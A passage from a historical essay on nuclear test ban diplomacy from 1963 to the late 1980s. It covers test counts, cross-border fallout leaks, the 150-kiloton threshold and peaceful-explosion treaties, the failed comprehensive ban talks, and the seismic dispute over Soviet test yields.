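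The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests was expensive and did not last. The Air Force and the Sandia weapons laboratory turned three jets into flying laboratories and flew practice missions. Scientists also used the jets to study solar eclipses. In January 1976 President Ford dropped the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The promise to test underground lasted much longer and made a full ban harder to negotiate, because a president who wanted one would have to give up a programme that the Senate had accepted as a condition of the partial ban. When President Clinton endorsed a full ban in 1995, he also attached safeguards, this time to keep weapons reliable without tests.

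### Before and after

The counts below come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which draws on the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater explosions.

| Years | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1958 | 130 | 21 | 75 | 0 |
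| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 43 | 110 | 136 | 2 |
| 1964–1968 | 0 | 229 | 0 | 75 |
| 1969–1973 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 99 |

The two countries conducted 517 tests in the ten years to 1963 and 563 in the ten years after, so the treaty did not slow testing much overall. The increase is not evidence that the treaty sped testing up, because the testing pause of 1958 to 1961 lowered the first figure.

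The treaty clearly reduced Soviet testing more than American testing, at least in number of tests. The United States was already testing mostly underground, where it conducted 100 of its 143 tests in 1962 and 1963. After the treaty it averaged 39 underground tests a year, down from 50. Kennedy's promise of a vigorous underground programme therefore protected one that already existed. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before 1964. It conducted nine in 1964 and no more than 24 in any year from 1965 to 1973, compared with 78 atmospheric tests in 1962, an unusually busy year.

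The tests also became smaller on average. All atmospheric tests combined released about 545 megatons, while the far more numerous underground tests up to 1992 released about 90. Some American underground tests still had fifty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

In 1963 nobody was sure how much designers could learn from underground tests, which is partly why the Chiefs wanted to be able to go back to testing in the atmosphere. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963, the country would have had missiles at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets as the new Minuteman III and Poseidon. He also credited the tests with reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were in flight, and with the possibility of an effective missile defence. Walske was defending his own programme, so he had reason to overstate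 its value. But both missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a separate target, and designers use tests to make such warheads small and light enough.

By then the laboratories and the military had more to lose from a full ban than in 1963, when underground testing had not yet proved useful. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who called the Limited Test Ban an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

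The treaty reduced atmospheric testing even though France and China stayed out. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, FAS's history of the negotiations, recounts that France had long insisted it would keep testing until the others agreed to nuclear disarmament. France carried out 46 atmospheric tests after the treaty, the last of them in 1974. China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, carried out 23, the last in 1980. The two countries therefore conducted 69 atmospheric tests in seventeen years, compared with 117 by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962 alone. Bechhoefer reported that radioactivity in the atmosphere had fallen steadily up to 1972 despite the French and Chinese tests.

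### Leaks across borders

No member tested in the atmosphere, in space or under water during the treaty's first ten years. Members complied less well with the rule against letting radioactive debris cross their borders. On 13 March 1964 an American underground test leaked, and instruments traced the debris across the southwestern United States. No other country reported detecting any, but the Soviet newspaper Izvestia warned that debris outside the United States would directly violate the treaty.

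The first serious case was Chagan, an explosion that Soviet engineers fired in the Semipalatinsk region of Kazakhstan on 15 January 1965 to dig a reservoir. In blasting out the crater, it also threw debris into the air. *Fallout Radioactivity due to the Underground Nuclear Test of U.S.S.R* (Kobayashi and Sasaki, 1965) reports an abnormal increase in fallout in Japan early on 20 January. According to the Associated Press, the Japanese weather bureau detected more radioactivity from Chagan than from China's open-air test three months earlier.

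Secretary of State Rusk asked the Soviet ambassador to explain, and the ambassador answered on 25 January that the amount of debris was too insignificant for there to be any question of a violation. The treaty has no exception for insignificant amounts, and on a plain reading the Soviet Union had broken it. But the head of the American disarmament agency told senators only that the event might have been "a technical violation", and a State Department spokesman said that governments would have to work out a "pragmatic meaning" of the rule from experience.

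Sometimes the evidence was unclear. In October 1966 the Soviets conducted a test of about one megaton on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, within fifteen minutes of a Chinese atmospheric test. A trade magazine reported that American instruments had picked up considerable debris in the Far East and Europe, but it may have been impossible to tell which test the debris came from.

The US Baneberry test of December 1970 also leaked radiation. It reached 86 workers, who had to be decontaminated, and Canadian authorities detected particles on their side of the border. By the standard the United States applied to Soviet tests, the leak violated the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

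The two governments dealt with such cases quietly. A State Department document published by the National Security Archive describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicize leaks. The agreement mattered more to Washington, where officials worried that publicity would bring criticism of nuclear testing in general. Complaints continued privately. In January 1975, American diplomats protested about two recent Soviet tests and counted 17 earlier ones that had sent debris abroad (State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*). By the end of the year the total had reached 22. Moscow had replied to one of the American notes that it had nothing to add to its earlier answer, according to the State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*. Washington made such complaints in public only later, as it did about a Soviet test in February 1987 (*Soviet N-test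 attacked*).

No member used a leak as grounds for withdrawal. An international body with an agreed limit on debris might have settled these cases more cleanly, though it might also have turned every leak into a public quarrel. The two governments protected the treaty by keeping quiet, but they also withheld news that might have turned people against underground testing.

### Did the treaty calm the public?

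Khrushchev had predicted that a partial ban would calm people's fear of fallout without stopping the arms race, and Boyer's evidence from the United States mostly supports his prediction. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, and especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and war soon dropped off the list of problems. American magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

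The most important American group was SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which had filled Madison Square Garden in 1960. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were together the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

The timing only partly supports blaming the treaty. The poll question was about war, not tests, and the six years between the two polls include the Cuban missile crisis and the later easing of tension. Much of the movement also turned to opposing the Vietnam War. In 1969, 63 percent of Americans listed that war among the country's main problems, and 2 percent listed the danger of nuclear war. Boyer adds other causes, including enthusiasm for nuclear power and a student left that cared more about poverty and civil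 rights. Outside the United States, the protests did not fade at once. About 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined the Easter marches against nuclear weapons in 1962, and half a million in twenty countries joined in 1964, the year after the treaty.

But Vietnam cannot be the whole explanation, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the big American escalation of February 1965. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that Americans had already turned to other things, and he cited the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and better relations with Moscow as reasons. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives a similar explanation for the decline of the wider movement, and adds that many activists were exhausted.

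The treaty probably mattered most because it ended the part of the problem that affected people's daily lives. In 1959, radioactive strontium had shown up in American wheat and milk. After 1963, new American and Soviet tests took place underground, and people who had worried about milk had no obvious reason to worry about these tests.

The treaty weakened a real source of public pressure for a full ban, but that pressure had already failed once to produce one. The public might have forced a full ban if atmospheric testing had gone on. The best evidence for this is a poll from late 1959, in which 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the pause then in force, which covered all tests. But protest was near its height from 1958 to 1963, and it still did not get the two governments past their disagreement over inspections.

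The Joint Chiefs had feared that a euphoric public would stop supporting the arms programme. A conservative columnist reported euphoria in October 1963, but the public mostly stopped opposing the programme.

### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Officially, both governments still wanted a full ban. President Johnson included one in his 1964 programme, but Washington kept to its April 1963 position on inspections, and Moscow said none were necessary. Bechhoefer gives three other reasons why the talks made no progress. Both sides wanted to keep improving their weapons. A full ban would also have needed an exception for peaceful explosions, which nobody knew how to write without opening a loophole for weapons. Finally, a full ban no longer looked like a good way to stop new countries from getting the bomb, because almost every test so far had worked, so a country could probably build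 a usable weapon without testing one.

From 1964 diplomats therefore gave priority to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gave up nuclear tests of every kind. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and could go on testing underground. The treaty's preamble refers to the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests.

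The repeated promise did little to restrain testing in the short run. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 73 tests in 1968 and 65 in 1969. But it gave states without nuclear weapons new grounds to complain. The 1963 promise had been a statement of intent in a treaty that bound every member equally, whereas in 1968 the nuclear powers repeated it to states that were forgoing the weapons the nuclear powers kept. Many of those states expected progress towards disarmament in return, and they had the same right to withdraw on three months' notice. According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, the US secretary of state and the head of the disarmament agency told President Carter in July 1978 that a full test ban was central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it would strengthen the 1968 treaty.

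By 1973 Bechhoefer thought both countries had slowed their underground testing and might have learned what they wanted from it. The counts show a slowdown only in the United States, from 56 tests in 1968 to 27 in 1972. The Soviet Union tested more in 1972 than in any other year since the treaty.

Some American politicians also still wanted a full ban. In the Congress of 1973 and 1974, a U.S. Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie held hearings on a resolution urging the president to propose a new treaty banning all underground tests. The resolution also urged him to suspend those tests immediately, for as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

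## 1974 to 1980: a yield limit, a rule for peaceful explosions, and new talks on a full ban

In July 1974, eleven years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping their underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. In 1976 they signed a second treaty extending the cap to nuclear explosions for civil purposes. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990, but both governments said they would keep to the limit. In 1977 they began new talks with Britain on a full ban. Those talks provide some evidence of whether the partial limits had helped.

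### A number for the summit

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had long planned to meet in Moscow in mid-1974, and both wanted an agreement to sign there. SALT II, a second treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers, would not be ready in time. Nixon also wanted to show that he still ran foreign policy despite the Watergate scandal, which forced him to resign a month after the summit.

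The National Academies say a high cap was chosen mainly because it avoided two problems. A full ban would have reopened the argument over on-site inspections and drawn opposition from the military and the weapons laboratories. The Ford administration gave a similar explanation in 1976, writing in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* that the two sides turned to further partial limits in the spring of 1974 because they were still deadlocked over inspections.

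Weapon designers could also accept a cap more easily than before. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. The Soviet weapons ministry and the Defence Ministry still wanted a sliding quota, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss it. The Soviet delegates also realized that the quota would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty allowing megaton tests would be hard to defend. The negotiators finished the text in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank.

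At an embassy reception in 1984, William Hyland, a former deputy of Henry Kissinger, told Timerbaev how the leaders had filled in the blank for the yield limit. The US military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this far too high and agreed on 200 with Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, but then decided that even 200 was too much. At the summit, Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev went into another room with two colleagues, came back and accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen.

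Timerbaev was not in the room and does not vouch for the story, though he thinks it fairly reliable. It fits what American officials later told senators in hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977). David McGiffert, an assistant secretary of defense, understood that the limit had been chosen more for political than military reasons. Vice Admiral Patrick Hannifin, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was related to the American test programme. Nobody claimed that seismologists needed a limit as high as 150 kilotons. Hannifin guessed that the United States could detect a Soviet test of around 10 kilotons anywhere in the country if the Soviets did not try to hide it.

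For tests in Nevada, the 1974 cap was also about fifteen times as high as the seismic limit the two sides had nearly agreed on in 1960.

### What the cap stopped

From 1969 to 1973, by Timerbaev's count, the United States conducted seven tests above 150 kilotons, about one in 23 of its tests, and the Soviet Union conducted 18, about one in five or six. His American figure may be too low, because it comes from a 1975 newspaper report and Washington had not announced all its tests by then. Even so, the great majority of tests in those years would have been legal under the cap.

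The cap applied only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the summit. The delay left time to negotiate a rule for civil explosions and let the laboratories finish their large tests. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his staff had anticipated the treaty and developed several high-yield weapons in two years instead of the usual four. McGiffert said these earlier tests, together with those still allowed, would provide suitable warheads for every delivery system then under consideration. The advance notice therefore sped up some of the work the cap would later have prevented.

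After March 1976 designers could no longer fire a new warhead at nearly full yield if that meant exceeding 150 kilotons, and this was the main thing they lost. Alfred Starbird, who ran the government's nuclear weapons programme, described how a warhead was usually developed. Designers first checked a concept against calculations, non-nuclear experiments and a few nuclear tests. The Pentagon then asked for a version that fitted a particular missile or bomb, which often meant small changes to the design. As a last step, the laboratories usually fired the finished version at least once at nearly full yield, because small changes could have large effects.

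They could partly get around this by testing some types of warhead at partial yield and estimating the rest, if the full yield was only somewhat above the cap. They could also reuse an old, proven design in a new missile. Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that this would make weapons heavier and bulkier and might use more nuclear material. Starbird expected that the laboratories could still meet the military's stated requirements and keep confidence in the existing large weapons for at least the treaty's first five-year term.

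Under the cap, both countries could still develop smaller weapons, such as artillery shells and many of the warheads for missiles that carried several each. They were moving toward smaller weapons anyway. McGiffert argued that the cap would still hurt the Soviet Union more, because the Soviets relied on larger warheads, which threatened American missile silos. Agnew replied that the United States had to assume the Soviets had already completed any large tests they thought useful.

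### Sharing data without inspectors

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), each country would use its own instruments, mainly seismometers, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's instruments. The treaty provided for no inspectors. In a protocol, the two sides agreed for the first time to exchange previously secret information about their test sites.

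Each side had to declare its weapon test sites and test only there. It had to give the other side the boundaries and geology of each testing area, and the coordinates of every test after it took place. For calibration, it also had to provide the yield, date, time, depth and location of two past or future tests in each geologically distinct area. The yields of these tests had to be at least 15 kilotons and as close to 150 as possible.

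American analysts could use two reported yields from an area to correct their estimates for how well the rock there transmitted energy from explosions. Central Intelligence Agency officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this could in theory reduce the bias in yield estimates almost to zero, leaving only random measurement error.

Even the testers could not predict yields exactly, and the laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as possible. The two governments therefore agreed separately that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

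But the two sides did not have to share the data until they exchanged ratification documents, in 1990. Until then the bias remained, and in the 1980s they argued over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the cap.

### Canals, gas wells and India's bomb

The TTBT covered only weapon tests. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States of America*, a nuclear device for digging a canal uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. If the Soviet Union could set off civil explosions of any size, it could test large weapons and call them civil. The negotiators did not have time to solve this before the summit, so they promised a separate treaty and began work on it in Moscow on 7 October 1974.

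By then the United States had almost given up on peaceful nuclear explosions. Its programme, Plowshare, had set off 27 between 1961 and 1973, the largest of 105 kilotons, to test whether they could dig canals, create storage caverns or release natural gas. It had cost more than 150 million dollars. American officials told senators in 1977 that they had stopped paying for it because the public disliked it, it might encourage other countries to build nuclear devices, and they doubted that it made economic sense. Timerbaev remembers a director of the programme telling him that the Americans had lost faith in it fairly quickly.

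The Soviet programme, which ran from 1965 to 1988 and included 124 explosions, was still growing. Paul Warnke, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated in 1977 that about half of the explosions so far had served the oil and gas industry, some of them by putting out fires at gas wells. About a third had sent shock waves deep into the earth to study its structure. Most were small, but Soviet engineers also wanted to divert the Pechora River, which flows north into the Arctic, towards the Caspian Sea. McGiffert said this could take 200 to 300 nuclear charges, and that the Soviets had once planned for many of them to exceed 150 kilotons. The new treaty therefore restricted mostly Soviet activity.

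India had meanwhile shown another problem with civil explosions. On 18 May 1974, less than seven weeks before the Moscow summit, it set off its first nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed contained underground explosions. But it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons benefit from peaceful explosions only if a nuclear-armed country carried them out.

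Senator Frank Church asked Warnke in 1977 whether a US-Soviet treaty on peaceful explosions would give other countries the same excuse India had used. Warnke answered that India had acted when there was no limit on such explosions, and that a limit was better than none. This did not really meet the objection, because India's device was far smaller than 150 kilotons and would have complied with the limit. Another American official, Philip Habib, had a better answer. He said the treaty at least made clear that peaceful explosions could bring military benefits.

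### Observers on Soviet soil

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) took about a year and a half to negotiate. Brezhnev and Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, signed it on 28 May 1976. It limits a single civil explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapon test, so neither side could gain by mislabelling a test. The treaties count any explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. An agreed statement, summarized in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America*, bars both sides from using peaceful explosions to develop new nuclear devices.

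Digging a canal might require setting off many charges almost at once, so the treaty allows group explosions of up to 1,500 kilotons in total, as long as no single charge exceeds 150 kilotons. Distant seismometers would record such a group as one large event, so a charge over the limit could go undetected. The treaty provides for more checking when the planned explosion is larger.

| Planned total yield | What the other side could check under the 1976 terms |
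|---|---|
| Any size | Information on the project before and after the explosion |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers at the site, if both sides agreed they were needed |
| Groups above 150 kilotons | Observers by right, with instruments in each hole to measure each charge |
| Groups above 500 kilotons | As above, plus a local network of seismometers to detect any hidden extra explosion |

The observers could confirm the local geology and check that the work matched its stated purpose, but they could not examine the nuclear device or seek information about its design. A Joint Consultative Commission would handle questions about compliance, unclear events and new technology, and could consider amendments.

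A rule on depth shows how the treaty left room for excavation. According to FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*, each charge had to be at least this deep:

depth in metres = 30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4).

For 150 kilotons that gives about 131 metres, a fifth as deep as American engineers would have buried a weapon test of that size. A charge that shallow could throw out earth, leave a crater and send radioactive debris abroad, as the Chagan explosion had in 1965. McGiffert doubted that the 1963 treaty allowed the Soviet river project at all.

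In 1963 Khrushchev refused to accept a single inspection. In 1976 his successors agreed to let American teams bring instruments deep into the Soviet Union to measure nuclear explosions. American officials considered this the treaty's most valuable result, and Timerbaev writes that such a detailed monitoring system was completely new in international practice.

The concession was limited. The Soviets would choose the place and date, and they could avoid observers altogether by keeping their explosions small. Under a full ban, inspectors would need to visit the site of a suspicious event that the host government said was an earthquake. Sayre Stevens of the CIA called the Soviet change of attitude a big departure, but acknowledged that observing an announced civil explosion was different from such an inspection.

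The Americans prepared to use their new right, and by 1977 the government's Nevada office had chosen observers, bought equipment and held field exercises. It expected each visit to involve about six to fifteen people and cost several hundred thousand dollars. But the Soviet Union conducted its last peaceful explosion in 1988, two years before the treaty entered into force, so American observers never attended one under the treaty's rules.

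### A step or a substitute?

Two American groups that wanted a full ban, the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists, opposed both treaties. They objected that the cap was far too high and unrelated to what seismologists could detect. The threshold treaty also contained no schedule for lowering the cap, so the cap might last for years and make tests below it look acceptable. They thought that the PNET would make peaceful explosions respectable and that its rules on observers had little to do with a full ban. Other critics, who wanted more freedom to test, complained that the cap restricted American weapons without achieving much and would be hard to verify.

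The senators who intended to vote for the treaties were hardly more enthusiastic. John Glenn suggested that TTBT might stand for "timid test ban treaty". Church said he had greeted the 1963 treaty as a breakthrough but now had doubts, because it had sped up underground testing. Clifford Case told them that, logically, they ought to join the groups that opposed the treaties.

Warnke admitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had first disliked the cap because, like the critics, he feared it would replace a full ban. He had changed his mind because talks on a full ban were now under way. He said the two treaties would bar larger tests if those talks took longer than expected. They would also provide precedents for sharing data and admitting observers, and ratifying them would show the Soviets that the United States carried out the agreements it signed.

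His argument depended on the talks succeeding. The treaties' supporters had also hoped to lower the cap in stages as confidence grew, and eventually to remove it. But when Glenn asked whether anyone was working on a lower cap, Warnke said there would be no purpose in negotiating one because the effort should go into a full ban. The talks failed, and with no lower cap under negotiation, the existing one stayed in place, as the critics had predicted.

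The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the two treaties on the condition that the government maintained a revised version of the four safeguards of 1963. Agnew wanted Congress to state openly that the laboratories could test right up to 150 kilotons. The military and a laboratory had again responded to partial limits by seeking assurances that testing would continue.

### Two treaties without ratification

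Nixon resigned before sending the TTBT to the Senate. Ford waited for the companion treaty because the two belonged together. He submitted both in July 1976, but did not want to risk a Senate debate during his election campaign.

President Carter, who took office in January 1977, at first asked the Senate to act promptly on ratification. Warnke and Habib warned that a failure to ratify would make the Soviets doubt the United States as a negotiating partner. But according to the National Academies, Carter did not want to make SALT II or a full test ban harder to ratify with an argument over a marginal agreement that both sides were already observing. President Reagan later asked for stronger verification, and the two governments did not agree on it until 1990.

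Each government said it would respect the limit as long as the other did, which kept most of the direct benefit of the cap. But this voluntary restraint also made ratification less urgent, and without ratification the governments did not exchange the calibration data or set up the PNET's commission. By the time the talks on a full ban got going, the governments had very little practice in checking each other.

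### The talks of 1977 to 1980

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Gromyko agreed in March 1977 to resume talks on a full ban. After preliminary meetings that summer, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations in Geneva in the autumn. They soon settled several disputes that had blocked a full ban in 1963.

The most important change was dropping the yearly quota of inspections. Any member of the treaty could ask to inspect the site of a suspicious event, as often as it liked, and the other government would either agree or explain why an inspection was unnecessary. This was close to the Soviet position. The United States accepted it because its officials had concluded that no government would let inspectors visit the site of a real secret test, whatever the treaty required. A refusal would itself be evidence to weigh. By this reasoning, the difference between three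 inspections and seven had mattered less in 1963 than both governments believed.

The two sides also agreed to ten automatic seismic stations in each country, with encryption to show that nobody had tampered with the data. In 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three such stations, and the United States had asked for eight to ten. Batzel estimated in 1977 that stations inside the Soviet Union would let analysts identify explosions of one or two kilotons in any kind of rock. Without them, a test below 10 to 20 kilotons in absorbent ground might go unidentified. All members would also exchange data from their own seismic stations.

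The Soviet Union accepted a halt to peaceful explosions for as long as the treaty lasted, unless the parties found a way to carry them out without military benefit. The work on the PNET probably helped. During those negotiations, neither side had found a way to allow larger civil explosions without also helping weapon designers, so they set the same limit for both kinds. Warnke concluded that if the limit for weapon tests fell to zero, the limit for peaceful explosions had to as well. The PNET did not prevent agreement on this point, although critics had feared it would protect the Soviet programme.

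It is harder to credit the partial treaties with the rest. Proposals for automatic stations dated from before 1963, and inspections on request came more from new thinking in Washington than from the rules for observers. Some of the Soviet negotiators had worked on the PNET, which may have made the talks easier. But the TTBT required seismologists to measure large explosions, not to find the small ones that matter under a full ban. Starbird wrote that the United States could not simply carry over the procedures of the two treaties.

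The treaty would last only a short time, reportedly three years, which let both sides put off their hardest problems. When it ended, the Soviets could raise peaceful explosions again and insist that France and China join. The US military could resume tests if it found faults in old weapons. The parties did not agree on what would happen after the treaty expired. The Soviets wanted to review and renew it, while the Americans wanted to negotiate and ratify it again. Some US officials wanted to commit the country in advance to resuming tests.

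The Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers of seismic stations in each country, but Britain refused to accept ten because its territory was so much smaller. The negotiators also never defined a nuclear test explosion, although laboratories could learn something about weapons from experiments that released no more energy than a few pounds of ordinary explosive.

### The laboratories object

The directors of the American weapons laboratories argued against a full ban in letters they gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They were mainly concerned about losing expertise. Agnew did not believe that the United States could keep its ability to design weapons for more than a few years without tests. Batzel expected the best scientists, especially the young ones, to leave. He thought those who stayed would eventually become incompetent without noticing, because they would have no experimental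 results to correct them. He also thought that only people with recent test experience could judge whether a small change to a rebuilt weapon was harmless.

Both men thought that the Soviet Union would have an advantage, because it could keep its scientists at work and might conduct small tests in secret. Warnke answered that any loss of confidence would affect both countries, and that a government less sure of its weapons would be less likely to strike first.

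The laboratories' case was stronger against a permanent ban than against a three-year one. Agnew himself expected that, with enough money and non-nuclear testing, the United States could maintain its existing weapons for at least ten years. Losing skilled staff was a more immediate danger, but a short ban with an option to resume testing would have given scientists some reason to stay and the laboratories a reason to prepare for its end.

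Their opposition mattered because Carter needed the support of senior military officers to get SALT II through the Senate, and some of them worried that ageing weapons might not stay reliable without tests. He therefore put off difficult decisions on the test ban, and the talks slowed. According to the National Academies, there is disagreement about how close the three governments came to a treaty. The governments had drafted most of the provisions, but even a finished treaty would have faced strong resistance in the Senate.

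In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter suspended the effort to ratify SALT II. The test-ban talks continued through 1980 without significant progress. The negotiators adjourned immediately after Ronald Reagan won the presidential election that November, and the three governments did not resume the talks. The 150-kiloton cap remained the only limit on the size of American and Soviet underground tests.

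## 1981 to 1990: the dispute over Soviet yields and how it was settled

The 150-kiloton cap limited the yield of each test, which neither government could measure directly on the other's territory. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from ground motion recorded thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s the US government told Congress that some of these estimates pointed to Soviet cheating, but many seismologists thought the estimates were too high.

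### From ground motion to kilotons

Analysts usually start with P waves, the compression waves that reach a distant station first, and average the magnitudes from many stations. They then convert the average into a yield with a relation of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Because b is about 0.8, an error of a tenth of a magnitude unit puts the yield estimate off by about a third.

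The value of a depends on the ground. The United States had derived its formula from its own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, because the movement of two tectonic plates is still deforming the region. Hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock much like that of the eastern United States, and this rock transmits the waves with little loss. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a stronger signal at distant stations than one of the same size in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the magnitude bias.

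American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

The size of the error for Soviet tests follows from constants that Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, take from earlier studies. For Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For Semipalatinsk, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. A Soviet test exactly at the legal limit then has a magnitude of

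4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 6.08

An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets

log₁₀(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

which is about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The remedy is to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on the size of the correction.

| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
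|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 5.88 | 260 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 5.68 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.63 | 130 kilotons |

### Half a correction

When the cap took effect in the spring of 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

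According to Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987), the government chose 0.2, although the evidence in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.4. Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and Marsh a defence analyst at a national laboratory. The government kept its formula secret, but with the published constants, a correction of 0.2 would make any Soviet test above about 80 kilotons look, on average, like a violation. Overestimating yields is sensible for an agency that must not miss a new Soviet weapon, but it is a poor basis for accusing a country of breaking a treaty, because it makes violations seem more likely than they are.

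Evernden and Marsh checked the bias in two ways that did not depend on the strength of P waves. The first used surface waves with about 20 seconds between crests. These waves lose little strength in hot rock, so one formula works for explosions in hard rock anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface-wave formula did. The second check used the travel times of P waves, which hot rock slows as well as weakens. The delay is closely related to the loss of strength, and from it Evernden and Marsh estimated a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

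Some seismologists had doubted the surface-wave method because a large explosion can release natural stress in the rock and distort the waves. Evernden and Marsh replied that colleagues now generally accepted that this had not skewed the results for Semipalatinsk. Still, even with a correction of 0.45, they estimated five of the largest Soviet tests at about 155 to 195 kilotons, with an average of 175, which was above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought local rock or a slight error in the formula could explain the excess.

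### "Likely" violations

In July 1982 the press reported that President Reagan wanted stronger verification terms before he would seek ratification of the two treaties of the 1970s. The Soviet Union refused to renegotiate, saying the treaties the two heads of state had signed were adequate. According to the National Academies, Reagan told Congress on 23 January 1984 that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the yield limit. The Soviet Union denied the charge and several American scientists publicly questioned it, but the administration repeated it for years.

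Critics of the treaty stressed the "factor of two" uncertainty in American yield estimates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the cap was basically unverifiable, since a 150-kiloton test would sometimes look like one of 300. In 1987 Robert Barker, a Pentagon witness, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been one of 300, and that violations of that size could matter militarily.

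An uncertainty of a factor of two means that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Barker's figure of 300 was therefore at the extreme end of the range. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1-in-40 chance of looking like a test of 150 or less. It would be just as likely to look like one of more than 600. If the errors are independent, the chance of two such tests both passing unnoticed is only about 1 in 1,600. A Soviet planner could not know in advance which way the error would go, so the uncertainty gave him little room to cheat.

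Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining methods. If each of n independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought a factor of 1.5 was achievable with existing knowledge. Calibration at the Soviet site could reduce it to about 1.3, the same as for American tests in Nevada. Combining methods does not remove a bias that affects every estimate, which is why calibration mattered so much.

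The same study found that, of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had best estimates that could come out above 150 kilotons. The same methods produced about as many apparent violations for American tests. If a country often tests at the limit, random error will put about half of the estimates for those tests slightly above it. The Livermore weapons laboratory was among the first to study the statistics of the Soviet tests, and in February 1987 one of its experts told senators that the pattern was consistent with compliance with the cap. Livermore had argued strongly against a full ban, so it had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets.

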